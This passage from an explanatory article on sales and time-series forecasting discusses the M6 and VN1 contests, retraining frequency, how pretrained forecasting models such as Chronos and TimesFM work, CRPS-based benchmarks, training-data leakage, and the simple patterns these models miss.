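Machine learning had no clear advantage. Among the most accurate fifth of teams, 14 used machine learning and 12 used time series methods. Even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark were overconfident. Outcomes to which they gave a probability above about 30% happened less often than they forecast. Averaging helped again. The mean forecast of all 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts beat the benchmark, although 100 of those teams did not beat it individually.

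The M6 doesn't contradict the M5. Walmart's sales follow a weekly pattern and respond to holidays, and a flexible model can learn both effects. Four-week share returns are almost entirely unpredictable, so a flexible model mostly adds variance.

### VN1 and the need for retraining

VN1, a contest that three supply-chain companies ran in October 2024, used retail data again. The data cover weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 retailers, mostly American online sellers, so they are more varied than the M5's. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) reports that LightGBM was among the top solutions, as it was in the M5.

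Zanotti used both datasets to test how quickly global models go out of date. Retailers often retrain their models whenever new sales figures arrive. Zanotti trained up to ten types of global model, from linear regression to neural networks, and tested them over a full year while varying the time between retrainings. Between retrainings, a model still receives the latest sales as inputs but applies rules it learned from older data.

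On the M5 data, most of the models' point forecasts had less than 5% more error without retraining for a year than with weekly retraining. On VN1, less frequent retraining improved accuracy. Quantile forecasts worsened slightly more, by up to about 6% on the M5 data. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%, although the reduction was smaller for the neural networks on the M5 data.

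These results suggest that the models had learned lasting patterns rather than the noise of particular weeks. But Zanotti tested forecasts for single products in single stores, where a loss of nearly 5% would matter because the M5's winner beat ES_bu by only 3% at that level. Zanotti attributes the results to stable demand in both datasets, so they may not hold after a sudden change in what customers buy. Zanotti's companion study on forecast stability also found that with less retraining, successive forecasts for the same date often changed less, which makes planning easier.

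### How pretrained models work

A pretrained forecasting model extends pooling from one retailer's products to many unrelated datasets. Its developers train a large neural network once, then apply it to new series without changing its weights, which they call zero-shot forecasting. Wang, Xue and colleagues (*AME-TS*, 2026) trained such a model at Amazon on 18 billion observations from about 3.5 million series in eight fields.

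Developers often add artificial series to the data used to train pretrained forecasting models. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists straight-line trends that change slope, seasonal patterns, and series generated by older forecasting methods, namely autoregressive and exponential smoothing models.

Most of these models are transformers, networks that learn how much weight to give each part of the input when interpreting the others. Developers first have to turn a series into units a transformer can process. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) describes two ways to do this.

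Amazon's first Chronos model treats the values in a time series like words. It puts the series on a common scale and sorts the values into a fixed set of bins. Suppose a shop sold 104 packets of coffee one month and 97 the next, and its average monthly sales are 100. Dividing by the average gives 1.04 and 0.97. If the bins are 0.05 wide, these values fall in the bins from 1.00 to 1.05 and from 0.95 to 1.00. The network assigns a probability to every bin for the next month, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the series and moves on to the following month. Repeating this process many times gives a distribution of possible future sales, which the program converts back into packets.

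Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai instead cut the series into patches, short stretches of consecutive values. Four weeks of daily sales could become four patches of seven days, so the network processes four units instead of 28. During training, Wang and colleagues hide the patches at the end of each series, and the network learns to fill them in.

A pretrained model, like any other global model, forecasts an unseen series from that series' recent past, but it has to infer from this history alone whether the series is coffee sales, rainfall or electricity prices. Pooling such different series risks more bias than pooling the products of one shop, and developers rely on very large networks to limit that bias.

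### CRPS and the public benchmarks

Benchmarks for these models usually score the whole forecast distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the M6's score with the five classes replaced by every possible value:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ Y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x, and Y is the actual value. The term 1(x ≥ Y) is 0 when x is below the actual value and 1 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. If a forecast gives equal probabilities to sales of zero and two units, and the shop sells two, then F(x) is 0.5 and 1(x ≥ Y) is 0 between 0 and 2, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. For a forecast of a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of one unit would have scored 1. CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles, and benchmarks approximate it with a limited set of quantiles, much as the M5 did.

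GIFT-Eval, one of the main benchmarks, has 97 test configurations from different fields. For each configuration, it divides a model's error by the error of the seasonal naive forecast, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. Another main benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks, 42 of which include explanatory variables. It reports skill, the percentage by which a model improves on the seasonal naive forecast. The scores below are from September 2026, as compiled in The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026).

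| Model | Developer | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | IBM | 0.467 | 0.685 | – |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | Datadog | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 0.478 | 0.697 | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | – | – | 47.3% |

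Google Research's *TimesFM-3* (August 31, 2026) presented a model that forecasts several related series in one pass. The model led until October 15, when, according to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), the largest Timestral model took first place among pretrained models on the benchmarks GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. The Timestral model has 209 million parameters, compared with 331 million for TimesFM-3.

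Pretrained models have improved quickly. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a 2024 Chronos model with 46 million parameters has a MASE of 0.892 on GIFT-Eval, only 11% better than the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM-3 is 33% better than the seasonal naive forecast.

However, the seasonal naive forecast is a weak benchmark. ES_bu beat it by 21% in the M5, so exponential smoothing might also achieve much of a large gain over it. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* describes independent evaluations as more measured than the papers that launch these models, and notes that some models get worse over long horizons.

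MASE, which the benchmarks use, also works poorly on series with many zeros. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) tested four Chronos models on daily rainfall data in which about 73% of days were dry. The smallest model's MASE score was identical to each larger model's on at least 97% of the test cases.

### Pretrained models on retail data

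Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared LightGBM with TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt (a faster, patch-based Chronos), Timestral and two other neural networks. They used four public datasets: M5, Favorita's sales, six product categories from Dominick's supermarkets, and Breakfast at the Frat. They recommend a plain average of LightGBM and a network that projects a description of each product forward one period at a time, given the planned prices and promotions. Neither model was pretrained; both learned from the retailer's own data. Their average had the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of dataset and level of detail.

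LightGBM forecast less accurately for products that Iyer and Dabbeeru had left out of its training data. Its scaled error rose by up to 0.311, and on one dataset it forecast only about two thirds of actual sales. When they removed the product's identity from the inputs, the error rose by at most 0.061. Trees that are given a product's identity can learn rules that apply only to that product. The M5 could not reveal this form of overfitting because its test period contained the same products as the training data. Pretrained models may have an advantage on unseen products, since every product in a shop is new to them.

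Wang and colleagues tested their own model, AME-TS, on the M5. They kept the M5 out of its pretraining data, then trained it further on Walmart's sales (fine-tuning). It reached a WRMSSE of 0.506, 2.7% better than YeonJun In's winning 0.520. But Ma and Fildes's single LightGBM model had reached 0.510, and one test period whose outcomes were already public can't establish that pretraining improves on boosted trees.

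### When the test series are in the training data

It can be hard to find test data that a pretrained model was not trained on. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 models and identified 401 datasets. Only about 24 of them (6%) had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. One dataset on Australian electricity demand served as training data for some models and as supposedly unseen test data for others. Datasets also circulate under different names and in rescaled versions, so developers can miss an overlap even when they look for it.

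Wang and colleagues note that the M5 data is also in the training data of many pretrained models. A good M5 score from such a model may partly reflect memorization.

A model can also benefit without having seen the test series, if it has seen related series from the same dates. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in Madrid in which a model forecast metro journeys without training on any metro data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the training data on buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period. The error was 43% lower, at 248, when those data continued through the test period.

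Nearly all the training series in that experiment were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues tried a case where a smaller share was related to the target. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the American S&P 500, and then used it to forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. Extending the training data for the seven indices to the end of 2020 cut the error up to May 1 by 12% but made practically no difference after that date.

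Yang and colleagues tested whether Chronos, a released model, had memorised its training data. Its training files contain daily records from one group of American rain gauges but not from neighbouring gauges in the same network. Memorisation should have made its forecasts better for the first group. They were slightly worse, as were those of five models from other developers whose listed training data don't include these gauges. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, they concluded that any advantage was below about 5% to 6% of the model's loss. Their test could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5% or more, so a small one may exist.

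They then added copies of rainfall records to new training data to see how many times a model must be trained on a series before it memorizes it. The number ranged from 8 to 80, depending on the model, except that Moirai showed no sign of memorization even after 320. They estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of the original rainfall records only about once in unaltered form, which would explain why they found no advantage.

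This doesn't rule out the problem for every model. TimesFM's developers also trained it on near-copies of the test series and on blends of those series with others, and they went through the training data several times. In an earlier experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, researchers retrained Moirai without the training portions of their benchmark's datasets. The original version scored better on most of the affected datasets.

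### Tuning to a public benchmark

Developers can overfit to a benchmark even if its data never enter the training set. The outcomes are public, so a developer can score many versions of a model and release the best. M5 teams could do the same with the leaderboard, but they then faced a blind final round, which these benchmarks lack. Developers can also choose datasets that favor their model. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the models could have looked like the best available on some selection of four test sets. The CRPS of the first five models in the table differs by only 5%, so a modest benefit from leakage or selection could change their order.

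GIFT-Eval addresses leakage by supplying separate training data, and fev-bench adjusts its scores for known overlaps between training and test data. Both remedies depend on developers knowing and reporting what they trained on. Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on anything but testing models only on data recorded after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This prevents both kinds of leakage, and live contests like the M6 already work this way.

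However, a model's score on new data can't show how much its old score was inflated, because the new data may be easier or harder to forecast. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from 2024 onward was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, and that this difference was about twice as large as the difference between the two groups of gauges. A fair comparison tests several models on the same new data, preferably including exponential smoothing and LightGBM.

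### Simple patterns that pretrained models miss

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models on artificial series whose best forecast is known. Its benchmark, SimpleTimeBench, has 28 kinds of series, including straight lines, regular waves, exponential growth and pure noise. Each model received 208 values and forecast the next 48.

Forecasts from Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai all tended to err towards the past average. On trends and cycles, between 66% and 80% of their forecasts fell on the same side of the true value as the average, where 50% would be ideal. This measure ignores the size of the error. On straight lines, 98% of Chronos-2's forecasts erred towards the average, but its error was only 1% of the error from forecasting the average itself. Chronos-2 did poorly on exponential growth, which a simple formula predicts exactly.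 Its forecasts rose too slowly, and its error was 37% of the naive forecast's.

These are errors of bias, the opposite of overfitting. They may come from a caution that improves forecasts elsewhere, as damping the trend did in the M3, because few businesses grow exponentially for long.

The models also made poor use of leading indicators. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave them a second series that ran 48 steps ahead of the first, so it contained every value they had to forecast. On random walks, Chronos-2's error fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the naive forecast, although copying the second series would have reduced it to zero. On water levels in the Delaware River, data from a gauge 100 miles away improved Chronos-2's forecasts by 6% and those of a linear model with 840 parameters by 24%. But the linear model started with a higher error, and with the added data the two models'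 errors were almost equal.

Fine-tuning only on exponential series more than halved some of the errors on those series. Fine-tuning on all 28 kinds of series at once brought only marginal gains, and Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the network's design can't accommodate so many patterns equally well. Chronos-2 does use a second series well when that series extends into the forecast period, so a shop can still give it planned prices and promotions.
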